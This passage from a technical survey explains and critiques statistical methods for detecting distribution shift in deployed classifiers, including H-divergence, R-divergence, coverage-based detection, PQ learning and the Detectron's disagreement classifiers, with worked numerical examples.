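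MMD results when the action is a point in a kernel's feature space and the loss is four times the squared distance from that point to φ(x), the feature vector of x. The best action for P is then its mean embedding μ_P, and H(P) is four times the mean squared distance of the feature vectors from μ_P. The mixture's best action is the midpoint of μ_P and μ_Q, which is MMD/2 from each. The excess loss is therefore 4 × (MMD/2)² = MMD². The squared-loss example has the same structure without the factor of four, so a difference of 1 between the means gave 0.25.

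The choice of loss determines which shifts the measure can detect. With squared loss on a single number, it detects only changes in the mean and, in the H-Min form, the variance. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) finds that f-divergences, a family based on density ratios that includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, also differ in which localised changes they are sensitive to. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be zero when P and Q differ, but argue that this matters little in practice because no test can guarantee its power against every possible shift from a finite sample.

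### Estimating H-divergence from samples

The estimator takes m points from each distribution, x₁, …, x_m from P and y₁, …, y_m from Q. It builds a sample from the mixture by tossing a coin for each i and keeping either x_i or y_i. For each of the three samples, it then finds the action with the lowest average loss and uses that loss as the estimate of H(M), H(P) or H(Q).

The mixture sample keeps only m of the 2m points because using all of them would bias the divergence. An action fitted to a sample looks better on that sample than it really is, and the effect is larger for smaller samples. With squared loss, the lowest average loss on m points has an expected value of (1 − 1/m) times the true variance. If the variance is 1, that is 0.90 for each sample of 10 points and 0.95 for a pooled sample of 20. Pooling would therefore produce an average divergence of 0.05 even with no shift, a fifth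 of what a real shift of one standard deviation produces. When all three samples have 10 points, the biases cancel. Zhao and colleagues report that pooling also made their test perform worse.

They prove that the estimate converges if the loss always lies between 0 and some constant C. Without a shift,

Pr[estimate ≥ t] ≤ 4 exp(−t²m / 2C²),

however many actions there are to choose from. With a shift, the same expression bounds the probability that the error exceeds t plus four times the Rademacher complexity of the losses, which measures how well the available actions can fit random noise. For a finite set of actions, or for a bounded set of parameters on which the loss depends smoothly, this complexity shrinks like 1/√m, so the total error does too.

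The condition on the loss excludes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, since −log a(x) has no upper limit. Zhao and colleagues show that no estimator of this divergence can work for all distributions. For example, suppose Q picks at random from a fixed list of a billion points that were drawn from a continuous P. A small sample from Q looks like a sample from P, but P gives those billion points a probability of zero, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is as large as it can be. In practice, one can cap the log loss.

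The bound is much too loose to set a threshold for a small window. At the 5% level, it requires an estimate of at least 0.94C with 10 points per sample and 0.30C with 100, while the true divergence can't exceed 0.5C in either form. Zhao and colleagues use a permutation test instead. This takes a lot of compute when the action is a neural network, because each shuffle changes all three samples, so 100 shuffles mean training about 300 networks.

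The estimator also assumes samples of equal size, so a window of 20 would use only 20 reference points. For a mean shift in a known score, this limit doubles the window size a test needs.

### Results on benchmarks

For images of digits, the H-divergence test of Zhao and colleagues used variational autoencoders as its actions. These networks learn to compress and regenerate data like their training examples, and the loss reflects how poorly a network models an image. With 200 digits per sample, the test distinguished real from generated digits every time, compared with 56% of the time for the deep kernel of Liu and colleagues.

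The advantage was smaller on the Higgs boson data. With 1,000 collisions per sample, H-divergence had 24% power and the deep kernel had 11%. The action here was a kernel density estimate, which models a distribution by placing a small bump on each data point.

These benchmarks give little guidance for a window of 20, since even the smallest has ten times as many points. *Detectron Workshop Presentation*, a set of slides on Ginsberg and colleagues' detector, lists classifier tests, deep-kernel MMD and H-divergence as unsuited to small samples. The presenters were promoting a competing method, but the binomial calculation supports their claim, at least for classifier tests.

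### The objection behind R-divergence

Zhilin Zhao and Cao (2023), in *R-divergence for Estimating Model-oriented Distribution Discrepancy*, object that H-divergence, from work led by Shengjia Zhao, trains and evaluates each model on the same few points. A network that overfits will have a low loss on its own training sample whether that sample came from P or Q. The losses are then similar even if P and Q are very different, so the test underestimates the difference.

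Their remedy is to train just one model, on the pooled data, and to compare its average loss on the two samples. If a* is the best action for the mixture, R-divergence is

R = |E_P[ℓ(X, a*)] − E_Q[ℓ(X, a*)]|.

They argue that a model trained on the mixture will not overfit either sample. As evidence, they report losses on the digits with 200 images per sample. Separate models had average losses of 111.7 and 118.9, a difference of 7.2. A single model trained on both samples had losses of 144.1 and 99.6, a difference of 44.5.

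R-divergence is nonzero only when the shared model has a higher loss on one distribution than on the other. With squared loss, for example, if the means are 0 and 1, the best guess for the mixture is 0.5. This guess is equally wrong for both distributions, so R-divergence is zero even though the means differ.

| Change from P to Q | H-Jensen–Shannon | H-Min | R-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from 0 to 1, variance stays at 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
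| Mean stays at 0, variance from 1 to 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Mean from 0 to 1, variance from 1 to 4 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 3 |

*Exact values under squared loss, with no sampling error.*

Zhao and Cao set the thresholds for their experiments by permutation, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. On the digits, R-divergence and H-divergence both had 100% power at every sample size, but the results for the collisions were very different.

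| Collisions per sample | Domain classifier, accuracy | Domain classifier, log odds | Deep kernel | H-divergence | R-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 10% | 11% | 24% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 40% | 40% | 69% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 59% | 45% | 70% | 93% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Power on the Higgs data, as Zhao and Cao report it.*

The R-divergence column is hard to reconcile with the others. R-divergence could detect a difference almost every time with 1,000 collisions per sample only if the average loss differed by at least about 0.17 standard deviations between the two kinds of collision. A domain classifier that used only this loss would have an accuracy of about 53% and, with 2,000 held-out points, a power of around 90%. The domain classifiers in the table had a power of 8% to 10%. They may have failed to learn a feature that the density estimate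 provides directly, but the R-divergence result needs independent confirmation. The paper also reports an average of 84.7% for H-divergence over six sample sizes, although the six values average 70.6%.

In the other experiments, the gains were smaller. Zhao and Cao compared CIFAR-10 with a corrupted version of it, using a ResNet-18. With 1,000 images per sample, R-divergence had 25% power and H-divergence had 12%. With 5,000 images, they had 75% and 62%, and with 10,000 both had 100%. On pairs of image styles, such as photographs and sketches, R-divergence averaged 85% power and H-divergence 71%. The models in these experiments were classifiers, whose losses depend on the true labels, so someone with an unlabelled window can use only the unsupervised versions, in which the model reconstructs its inputs or estimates their density.

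### Whether overfitting matters with a permutation threshold

Setting the threshold by permutation answers part of the objection, because overfitting lowers the estimates from the shuffled data too. The calibration runs of Ginsberg and colleagues account for training and testing on the same inputs in a similar way. With squared loss and 10 points per sample, all the fitted losses are about 10% too low, with or without shuffling, so the ranking hardly changes. A difference of 44.5 is also not necessarily better evidence than one of 7.2, because the strength of the evidence depends on how far each lies from the values that shuffling produces. H-divergence detected the difference every time on the digits that Zhao and Cao chose to illustrate the overfitting.

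Extreme overfitting does leave the test with little power, though. If a network can memorise every image, its loss is close to zero on the original samples and on every shuffled version, so the estimates are all nearly the same. Permutation keeps the false-alarm rate correct but can't restore the lost power. The objection therefore holds for models that are too flexible for the window, which probably include most neural networks trained from scratch on 20 inputs.

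R-divergence only partly avoids this. It evaluates the shared model on the same points used to train it, and a network that memorised the pooled data would have a loss near zero on both samples. Pooling doubles the number of points the network would have to memorise, which makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The experiments also don't establish that less overfitting caused the gains, because R-divergence and H-divergence respond to different changes. A fairer comparison would measure H-divergence on held-out points, with the same models.

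The theory for R-divergence is also weaker. Zhao and Cao bound the error of their estimate by several terms that shrink as the samples grow, plus twice the L-divergence, which is the largest difference in expected loss between P and Q for any model in the class. This last term doesn't shrink, and it is at least twice the R-divergence, so when there is a shift, the bound allows an estimate of zero however large the samples are. The estimate may still converge in practice, and a separate result gives a better bound when the L-divergence is very small.

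A permutation test with R-divergence requires training the model only once, a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the argument about overfitting. Shuffling points between the two samples leaves the pooled data unchanged, so the user can record the trained model's loss on each point and shuffle only those losses. The procedure is then a permutation test on the average of a single score, so the window sizes calculated for such scores apply.

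If the pool contains 10,000 reference points and 20 new ones, the shared model will be almost the same as a model trained on the reference points alone. The test then amounts to checking whether a model of the reference data has an unusual average loss on the new points. Giving the new points more weight would let them influence the model, but the model would then change with every shuffle, and the user would have to retrain it each time.

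## Detecting shift from how often a selective classifier abstains

A classifier that abstains when it is unsure will usually abstain more often on unfamiliar data. Bar-Shalom and colleagues' coverage-based detection uses this to test for shift without training another model. It sets ten confidence thresholds on source data and counts how many of the window's inputs pass each one. The method uses these thresholds only for monitoring, so the deployed classifier can still answer every input. In their experiments, the confidence score is one minus the entropy of the class probabilities, so it is high when one class gets nearly all the probability.

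### A lower bound on coverage

For each target coverage c*, the method searches for a threshold that at least a fraction c* of all source inputs would pass. A finite reference set gives only an estimate of that fraction. If 549 of 1,000 reference inputs pass a threshold, the true coverage could be somewhat below 54.9%.

Let K be the number of reference inputs that pass, out of m. If the true coverage were b, the probability that at most K pass would be

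Σ_{j=0}^{K} (m choose j) bʲ (1 − b)^(m−j).

This probability falls as b rises, and the bound b* is the smallest b at which it is at most 1 − δ, where δ is a small error probability. With 549 passes out of 1,000 and δ = 0.1%, the bound is 50.0%. Apart from a difference of one in the count, this is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends the Clopper–Pearson bound for setting cautious abstention thresholds.

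A binary search finds the threshold. The program sorts the 1,000 reference inputs from least to most confident and first sets the threshold at the confidence of the 501st, so that 500 inputs pass. The lower bound on coverage is then about 45%. If the target is 50%, that is too low, so the program lowers the threshold to the confidence of the 251st input. Now 750 inputs pass, and the bound is about 71%. The program then raises the threshold to the confidence of the 376th input, which gives a bound of 58%. Each step halves the remaining range, and after ten steps the search ends at the 452nd input, with 549 inputs passing. Each of the ten bounds uses a tenth of the allowed error. If the total allowed error is 1%, the probability that any of the ten bounds exceeds the true coverage is at most 1%.

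More reference data bring the bound closer to the observed coverage. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used 49,000 ImageNet photographs. At that size, a threshold that 50.7% of the reference images pass is enough to guarantee 50% coverage.

### From ten coverages to one p-value

The detector repeats the search for ten target coverages, evenly spaced from 0.1 and stopping short of 1. On a new window it measures the empirical coverage ĉ_j at each threshold and averages the shortfalls,

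V = (1/10) Σ_j max(b*_j − ĉ_j, 0).

The table works this out for a window of 20 inputs, with a reference set so large that the bounds equal the true coverages.

| Bound | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that pass | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Coverage | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
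| Shortfall | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

*An invented window of 20 inputs.*

The shortfalls add up to 0.90, so V = 0.09. The detector uses a t-test to check whether V is significantly above zero, treating V as the average of 200 terms, one for each input at each threshold. A term is b*_j − 1 if the input passes threshold j and b*_j if it doesn't, but all the terms for a threshold are zero if the window meets that threshold's bound. The terms have a standard deviation of 0.42, so the standard error is 0.42/√200 = 0.030. V is three standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.15%.

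Each shortfall is also a gap between the two distribution functions that a KS test of the confidence score would compare. V averages the gaps at ten points instead of taking the largest, as the KS test does, and counts only gaps in the direction of lower confidence.

Several thresholds work better than one because different shifts show up at different thresholds. Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran the detector on 1,000 images from ImageNet-O, natural photographs that are out-of-distribution for ImageNet classifiers. The window met its bound at a coverage of 0.9 and fell furthest short at about 0.4, so few of these images were among the very least confident, but far fewer than usual reached high confidence. The detector performed relatively poorly with a single threshold. Entropy did slightly better than the probability of the top class as the confidence measure.

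### What a detection costs

Once the thresholds and bounds are computed, the detector uses only those twenty numbers, so the time per window doesn't depend on the size of the reference set. In a preprint, Bar-Shalom and colleagues report 0.00047 seconds for a window of 10, compared with 95 seconds for KS tests on the class probabilities with a million reference points. They simulated the million points because the ImageNet validation set has only 50,000 images. The final paper gives times of 0.00052 and 97 seconds.

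Much of that gap comes from sorting the reference values again for every window, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues include in the running time they give for the KS tests. A user could instead sort the values once and then find each new value's place among a million in about 20 steps. Storing a million values for each of 1,000 classes would still take a lot of memory. A t-test on the average confidence takes as little time and memory as coverage-based detection, since it needs only the mean and standard deviation of the reference scores.

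### Why the t-test raises too many alarms

The guarantee applies to expected coverage, the share of all source inputs that pass a threshold. A single window's coverage varies around that value and falls below it about half the time. If the true coverage and the bound are both 0.5, an unshifted window of 10 inputs has coverage at or below the bound with probability 0.62, and strictly below it with probability 0.38.

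Bar-Shalom and colleagues say that coverage is highly unlikely to fall below their bound without a shift. They illustrate this with one unshifted window of 1,000 images, whose coverage was slightly above the bound at every threshold. But even with a window that large and 49,000 reference images, coverage has about a 32% chance of falling below a bound of 0.5. For small windows, a bound that held 99% of the time would have to be much lower. With a true coverage of 0.5 and a window of 20 inputs, it would be 0.25.

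So the t-test's null hypothesis, that V is zero, is false even when nothing has shifted. V can't be negative, and chance shortfalls raise its average to about 0.04 in unshifted windows of 20.

The t-test also treats the 200 terms as independent, but they come from only 20 inputs, and an input that fails the lowest threshold also fails the other nine. In the example, the 200 terms carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the true standard error is 0.071 instead of 0.030. An unshifted window would produce a V of 0.09 or more over 10% of the time, so the p-value of 0.15% is far too low. Bar-Shalom and colleagues justify the t-test by saying that the number of terms is far above 30, but that rule of thumb applies only to independent terms.

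If the detector counted surpluses as well as shortfalls, so that they could cancel, the t-test at a nominal level of 5% would report a shift in an estimated 24% of unshifted windows of 20 inputs. The real detector replaces the surpluses with zeros, which can only increase the t-statistic, so its false-alarm rate must be at least as high. A larger window doesn't fix this, because each added input brings ten more dependent terms.

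### Calibrating on source windows

The remedy is to keep V but replace the t-test with a cut-off set on windows of held-out source data, as Ginsberg and colleagues do for their detector. These windows have the same chance shortfalls and the same dependence between thresholds as an unshifted deployment window, so neither distorts the result. For 20 inputs, a large reference set and a 5% false-alarm rate, the cut-off is about 0.12 or slightly more, so the example's 0.09 would not raise an alarm.

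If the inputs are independent, a program can simulate thousands of unshifted windows, so the user doesn't need real ones. Only the rank of an input's confidence among source inputs matters, and without a shift that rank is uniformly distributed. The program can therefore generate each window by drawing 20 random numbers between 0 and 1.

After calibration, the test's validity no longer depends on the coverage guarantee. Any ten fixed thresholds would give a valid test, and δ is just another setting. The calibrated test also has ordinary power. If confidence is normally distributed and its mean falls by half a standard deviation, the test needs roughly 27 inputs for 80% power, compared with 25 for the best test of the same score.

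The false-alarm problem isn't visible in the published results because the measures reported don't depend on the nominal 5% level. AUROC, for example, depends only on how the detector ranks shifted windows against unshifted ones. Dividing every p-value by ten would leave it unchanged, even though the detector would raise many more false alarms. Bar-Shalom and colleagues do report a false-alarm rate, but at the cut-off that catches 95% of shifted windows, and a user can't find that cut-off without examples of the shift. With a ResNet50 network and windows of 10, it also flagged 84% of the unshifted windows. Their ranking of methods could therefore be right even though the p-values are wrong.

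### Shifts that make the model more confident

If a shift makes the classifier more confident at every level, all the coverages rise above their bounds and V is zero. The t-test can't detect such a shift, and calibration doesn't help. For instance, a new dye might make healthy patches look like very clear cases of tumour.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) illustrates this risk with a detector that tracks the share of inputs in a classifier's margin, the region around the decision boundary where it is unsure. This share equals one minus the coverage at a single threshold. The detector is based on the idea that changes far from the boundary rarely cause errors. In one test with artificial data, two shifts of equal size moved points in opposite directions. The shift away from the margin left both the error rate and the margin share almost unchanged,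 while the shift towards it raised the error rate by 5 percentage points and the margin share by 42. A measure of the distance between the input distributions had the same value for both shifts.

In another test, the classes were tightly packed and many points started out in the margin. The shift moved points out of it, so the share of data in the margin fell by 72 percentage points while the error rose by 41. A detector that responded only to falling confidence would have missed this, so the 2017 method raises an alarm for a change in either direction.

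Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe a similar extension in an appendix. It computes upper bounds on coverage in the same way, adds up the amounts by which the window's coverage exceeds them, and combines the total with V. They left it out of the main paper because none of their shifts made the models overconfident. Those shifts were mostly noise, rotation, zoom and adversarial changes, so the finding may not carry over to a new hospital or different patients. The extension also keeps the t-test, which becomes even less suitable because, in a window of 20, chance alone will nearly always put some coverage below its lower bound or above its upper one. With a calibrated threshold, testing in both directions requires about a quarter more data, as for any two-sided test of a single score.

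Some harmful shifts don't change confidence much in either direction. When every feature in the artificial data moved at once, the error rose by 50 percentage points but the margin share changed by no more than 5. The 2017 paper describes such drastic shifts as rare in practice and leaves them to methods that look for novel inputs. Using more thresholds might detect some of these shifts.

### Why the bound on selective risk needs labels

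Coverage is only a stand-in for what the user cares about, which is how often the classifier is wrong when it answers. The name for this is selective risk. With g(x) = 1 when the classifier answers and a loss ℓ of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it is

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / E[g(x)].

Geifman and El-Yaniv had earlier derived a bound on selective risk similar to the one on coverage. That bound could also be used to detect shifts, but the loss depends on the true label y, so somebody would have to label every input that the classifier answers.

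Labelled source data can certify a classifier's risk only on source data. *ShiftGuard* (2026) certifies this risk for CIFAR-10 using 1,000 labelled images and Clopper–Pearson bounds. At a target error of 5%, a threshold on entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong. If the deployment data shift, the certificate no longer applies, and the calculation would not show this without new labels.

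Shift can also make the ranking by confidence worse. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction, compared selective classifiers with an ideal one that would abstain on exactly the inputs it gets wrong. As the shift grew, the real classifiers fell further behind the ideal on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on the tumour patches from a different hospital. A drop in coverage therefore doesn't mean that the model's remaining answers can be trusted.

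### Other detectors based on confidence

Researchers have used confidence to detect shifts since at least 2009, when Dries and Rückert proposed KS, rank-sum and t-tests on a classifier's outputs. Recent systems often monitor confidence directly instead of counting abstentions. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) subtracts the average entropy of the reference set from that of the window, so the sign of the result shows whether entropy rose or fell. *Suitability Filter* (2025) evaluates a classifier on unlabelled data by using entropy, the top probability and similar scores to predict whether each answer is correct.

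*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) monitors language models that choose between listed options. It records the entropy, the top probability and the gap in probability between the two most likely options. It also compares how often the model predicts each option in windows of 50 predictions with that option's usual frequency. It avoids the main fault of the t-test on V by setting every alarm level by simulation, so that at most 5% of streams without a shift ever raise an alarm.

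Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, address a related kind of dependence, which arises when a detector compares many new inputs with the same few reference points. Suppose there are 20 calibration images. Their entropies divide the line into 21 intervals, and without a shift the first new image is equally likely to fall in any of them. If it falls in the top interval, that interval is probably a wide one, so the probability that the second image also falls there rises from 1/21 to 2/22. In general, the probability for an interval that already holds N of the first t − 1 new images is

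(1 + N) / (n + t),

where n is the number of calibration images. The detector places bets against these probabilities, starting with one unit of money, and reports a shift if its wealth reaches 20. Without a shift, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, however long the stream.

Kuang and Xia tested the detector on CIFAR-10 images with severe corruptions, using the entropy of a small pretrained network. With 20, 30 and 50 calibration images, it caught 80% of the shifts within 28, 23 and 20 new images respectively. This version bets on a general rise or fall in entropy. A second version bets on whether values move towards the extremes or the middle, so it detects changes in spread that the first misses. Splitting the initial money between the two versions covered both kinds of shift but raised the delays to 40, 28 and 26 images.

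Their analysis also gives a limit on what any such detector can do with little reference data. If the score is normal and shifts by μ standard deviations, the probability of ever detecting the shift is at most

Φ(√n |μ| − 1.645)

for any method that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% whatever the source distribution is. With 20 calibration images and a shift of half a standard deviation, that is 72%, even for an endless stream. A window of 20 has the same power when the reference data are unlimited. With 50 calibration images, the limit rises to 97%.

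## Training classifiers to disagree on the new data

A detector based on confidence misses a shift if the classifier stays confident on the new inputs, even when its answers are wrong. Another approach is to look for a second classifier that does about as well on the training distribution but answers differently on the new inputs. If one is easy to find, the training data don't determine the right answers for those inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues based their detector, the Detectron, on this idea, which comes from PQ learning, a theory of selective classification.

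### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, asked what a classifier can guarantee when Q may be any distribution at all. Their learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h answers, and it abstains on all others. Let rej_P be the probability that an input from P falls outside S, and err_Q the probability that an input from Q falls inside S and h gets it wrong. A PQ learner must satisfy

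Pr[rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for every P and Q, where ε and δ are small numbers that the user chooses.

The definition limits abstentions on P rather than Q because the learner should abstain on nearly everything from Q if the two distributions have nothing in common. When they overlap, the abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs.

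The learner needs the unlabelled inputs from Q. Suppose an attacker finds one image that a classifier gets wrong and submits thousands of nearly identical copies. Each copy looks ordinary, so a classifier that fixed its abstention rule beforehand will misclassify them all instead of abstaining. Only a method that examines the copies together can detect the cluster. When Goldwasser and colleagues tried this attack on handwritten letters, a selective network trained only on source data got all the copies wrong.

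### The Rejectron algorithm

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h on the labelled source data.
2. Search the same class of models for a classifier c that contradicts h on as many target inputs as possible. Each contradiction earns one point, and each source input on which c and h differ costs n + 1 points.
3. Abstain from now on wherever c and h differ, and repeat the search with the remaining target inputs.
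4. Stop when the best score is at most εn.

All n contradictions are worth only n points in total, less than agreement on one source input, so the search never gives up such agreement to gain contradictions. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, so there are at most ten rounds when ε = 0.1.

The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the true labelling rule belongs to the class of models. Both h and the true rule then fit the source data perfectly, so the true rule is a candidate for c. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the target inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on exactly those inputs while agreeing with it on all the source data, so the algorithm would not have stopped. Abstentions on P are rare because S contains every training input, and a set of this kind that contains all of a large enough training sample usually contains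 most of P.

With probability 1 − δ, Rejectron abstains on at most a share ε* of P and errs on at most 2ε* of Q, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. For classifiers with a flat boundary, it is the number of input features plus one. With nine features and δ = 5%, limiting abstentions to 10% and errors to 20% takes about 100,000 inputs from each distribution. Part of this requirement is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that against an attacker who chooses the target inputs, the sum of errors and abstentions can't shrink faster than √(d/m), where m is the size of the smaller sample, so more source data can't make up for a small window.

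Ginsberg and colleagues list several reasons why Rejectron is unusable on ordinary problems. It handles only two classes and assumes a training routine that always finds the best classifier. To impose the penalty with such a routine, it copies each source input n + 1 times, which would mean about 91 billion training examples for the 302,436 tumour patches. Most importantly, it does nothing to control overfitting. A large neural network can memorise any labels for the target inputs, so it could contradict h on all of them even without a shift.

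Label noise weakens the guarantee too. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on up to 2% of inputs from each distribution, no algorithm can guarantee that both abstentions and errors stay below 5%. In their experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler method related to Rejectron. They trained a single domain classifier on 56,000 source letters and 48,000 target letters, then abstained on letters it classified as target data.

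### A loss that rewards contradiction

The Detectron tests for shift by training copies of the deployed model f to contradict it on as much of the window as possible. Each copy, called a constrained disagreement classifier, must stay about as accurate as f on fresh source data.

With two classes, training a copy to contradict f just means reversing f's labels on the window. With more classes, there are several ways to disagree. Ginsberg and colleagues use the average log loss over every class except the one f predicts. If the copy gives class c a probability ŷ_c and there are N classes, the loss on a window input x is

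−[1 / (N − 1)] × Σ_{c ≠ f(x)} log ŷ_c.

Suppose there are three classes and f predicts class 1. A copy that agrees, with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), has a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Changing the probabilities to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) lowers the loss to −ln 0.4 = 0.92, and the minimum is ln 2 = 0.69, at (0, 0.5, 0.5). Maximising the usual log loss for class 1 instead would make training unstable, because that loss grows without limit as the probability of class 1 approaches zero.

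The loss is lower when a classifier spreads its probability across the classes f did not predict than when it confidently picks one of them. Probabilities of (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) contradict f almost completely, but their loss is 2.31, slightly worse than that of the copy that agreed with f. Favouring uncertainty in this way suits a detector that later measures entropy, but it can reduce the number of contradictions.

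*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* addresses this weakness.

This 2025 paper proposes a replacement because the old loss is Bayes inconsistent, meaning that minimising it perfectly, with unlimited data, can still produce the wrong decisions. Suppose some source and window inputs look alike, so that a copy must treat them the same way. Let A be the total weight on agreeing with f there and B the total weight on contradicting it. The copy should contradict f whenever B exceeds A. But the old loss divides B equally among the other classes, so with five classes the copy still agrees with f unless B is more than four times A. With two classes this problem disappears and the old and new losses are identical, so the paper tests them on heart-disease records with five levels of severity, using windows of 10, 20 and 50 patients and 500 repetitions.

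Decision trees and other models that don't learn by gradient descent need a different procedure. Ginsberg and colleagues copy each window input N − 1 times, give each copy a different one of the labels that f did not predict, and weight each copy by 1/(N − 1). For models trained on log loss, this is equivalent to the formula.

### Keeping source accuracy first

A copy's total loss is the ordinary log loss on the labelled source data plus λ times the disagreement loss on the window. Ginsberg and colleagues use a counting argument like Rejectron's to set λ = 1/(n + 1) for a window of n inputs. If a correct answer on a source input scores 1 and a contradiction on a window input scores λ, then contradicting f on all 20 inputs of a window scores 20/21, which is less than one correct source answer. The weight λ replaces the billions of copies of source examples that Rejectron uses.

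The argument is based on counts of right and wrong answers, but training minimises log loss, which also depends on how confident the classifier is. Reducing the loss on one window input from 2.30 to 0.92 lowers the total loss by 1.39/21, or about 0.066. Lowering the probability of the correct label on one source input from 95% to 89% raises it by about the same amount. Training can therefore make a copy slightly less confident on source data to produce contradictions, so the weight alone doesn't guarantee that the copy's accuracy stays the same.

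The Detectron checks each copy on held-out validation data and stops training if accuracy falls by more than 5 percentage points. If the window comes from the training distribution P, many source inputs resemble the window's inputs and have labels that agree with the original classifier f. A copy can contradict f mainly by memorising individual window inputs, which tends to lower its accuracy on other source data. If the window's inputs are unlike the source data, a copy can change its answers on them without losing that accuracy.

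When the window has few inputs, it helps to include all of them in every training batch. Each pass through the source data then counts the window once per batch, which gives it too much weight, so the user has to divide λ by the number of batches to compensate.

### From contradictions to a decision

One copy may not disagree with f on every input where disagreement is possible. The Detectron therefore trains up to five copies in sequence, removing the inputs on which each one disagrees with f before training the next. Suppose the window has 20 patches. If the first copy disagrees with f on seven, the second on three of the remaining thirteen, and the others on none, the disagreement rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%.

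The disagreement rate means little by itself, because the copies were trained to disagree with f on those same patches. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the rates from 100 calibration windows of source data, each with its own copies. A rate of 50% raises an alarm if that percentile is 35%, but not if it is 60%.

Ginsberg and colleagues suggest that the user can tune the training on either source data or the new window, then apply the same settings to the other. Tuning on the new window seems unsafe, because settings chosen for producing many contradictions on that window are biased towards it over the calibration windows, which raises the false-alarm rate. Tuning on source windows avoids this problem.

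### What the theorem proves

Ginsberg and colleagues also prove a result for a version that trains on one part of the window and tests on the rest. Let g be a classifier that agrees with f on the training data. Count how often g contradicts f on n fresh inputs from Q and on n fresh inputs from P. If the probability that the count for Q is higher exceeds

p* = ½[1 − (2n choose n) / 4ⁿ],

then P and Q must differ. For n = 10, p* is 0.41, and it approaches 0.5 as n grows.

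The proof relies on symmetry. Without a shift, each count is equally likely to be the higher one, and sometimes they tie. Ties are least likely when g disagrees with f half the time. With n = 10, the probability of a tie is then 17.6%, so each count has a 41.2% chance of being higher.

The theorem concerns a probability, so a user still needs a statistical test to interpret a single comparison. Even without a shift, they could find more contradictions on the new inputs in up to 41% of comparisons. The proof would also work for any other yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether an image is unusually bright. It shows that a difference in contradiction rates implies a shift, but not why contradictions should be a sensitive sign of one.

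A second result gives the probability that g contradicts f more often on Q than on P, given the observed counts and assuming that every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. Suppose g contradicts f on 10% of 10,000 source inputs and on 3 of 20 window inputs. The formula gives an 85% probability that the rate is higher on Q. Ginsberg and colleagues mention 80% as a possible level for taking action, but 3 or more contradictions occur in 32% of unshifted windows, and each of those windows would raise a false alarm. This happens because the formula starts with a 90% probability that the rate on Q exceeds 10%, before counting any data from the window. It is therefore a poor substitute for a test with a set false-alarm rate.

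### Giving up the held-out sample

The theorem requires fresh window inputs, so the user would have to split the window and lose power. For example, if g contradicts f on 10% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, a test at the 5% level has 76% power with 20 fresh inputs and 35% with 10.

The Detectron instead trains the copies and measures their disagreement on the whole window, so the theorem no longer applies and the disagreement rate no longer estimates how often the copies would contradict f on fresh inputs. Calibration still controls false alarms, but power depends on contradictions being easier to learn on shifted data than on source data, which has to be checked by experiment.

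### The entropy variant

The disagreement rate ignores changes in probability that don't change a copy's most likely class. Suppose f gives a patch a 95% probability of tumour. Five copies that give it 85% on average remain close to f's prediction, while five that give it 55% on average are close to contradicting it. As long as every copy still ranks tumour first, neither case adds to the disagreement rate.

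A second version of the Detectron averages the probabilities of f and all the copies, then computes the entropy of that average for each input. In the example, the average is 87% in the first case and 62% in the second, and the entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two classes.

A KS test then compares the entropies in the real window with the pooled entropies from the calibration windows. Its p-value isn't valid by itself, because the same copies trained on all of a window's inputs, so the entropies depend on each other. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore also compute a p-value for each calibration window, by comparing its entropies with those from the other 99. The detector reports a shift if the real window's p-value is below the 5th percentile of these 100 values.

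Entropy was about as powerful as the disagreement rate on images and more powerful on heart-disease records, and Ginsberg and colleagues recommend it for detecting as many shifts as possible. The disagreement rate is easier to interpret because it identifies inputs whose answers are in doubt. Entropy can be misleading for single inputs. If f is certain of one class and all five copies are certain of the other, the entropy is 0.45, compared with 0.69 if only three copies contradict f.

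### Evidence on how it works

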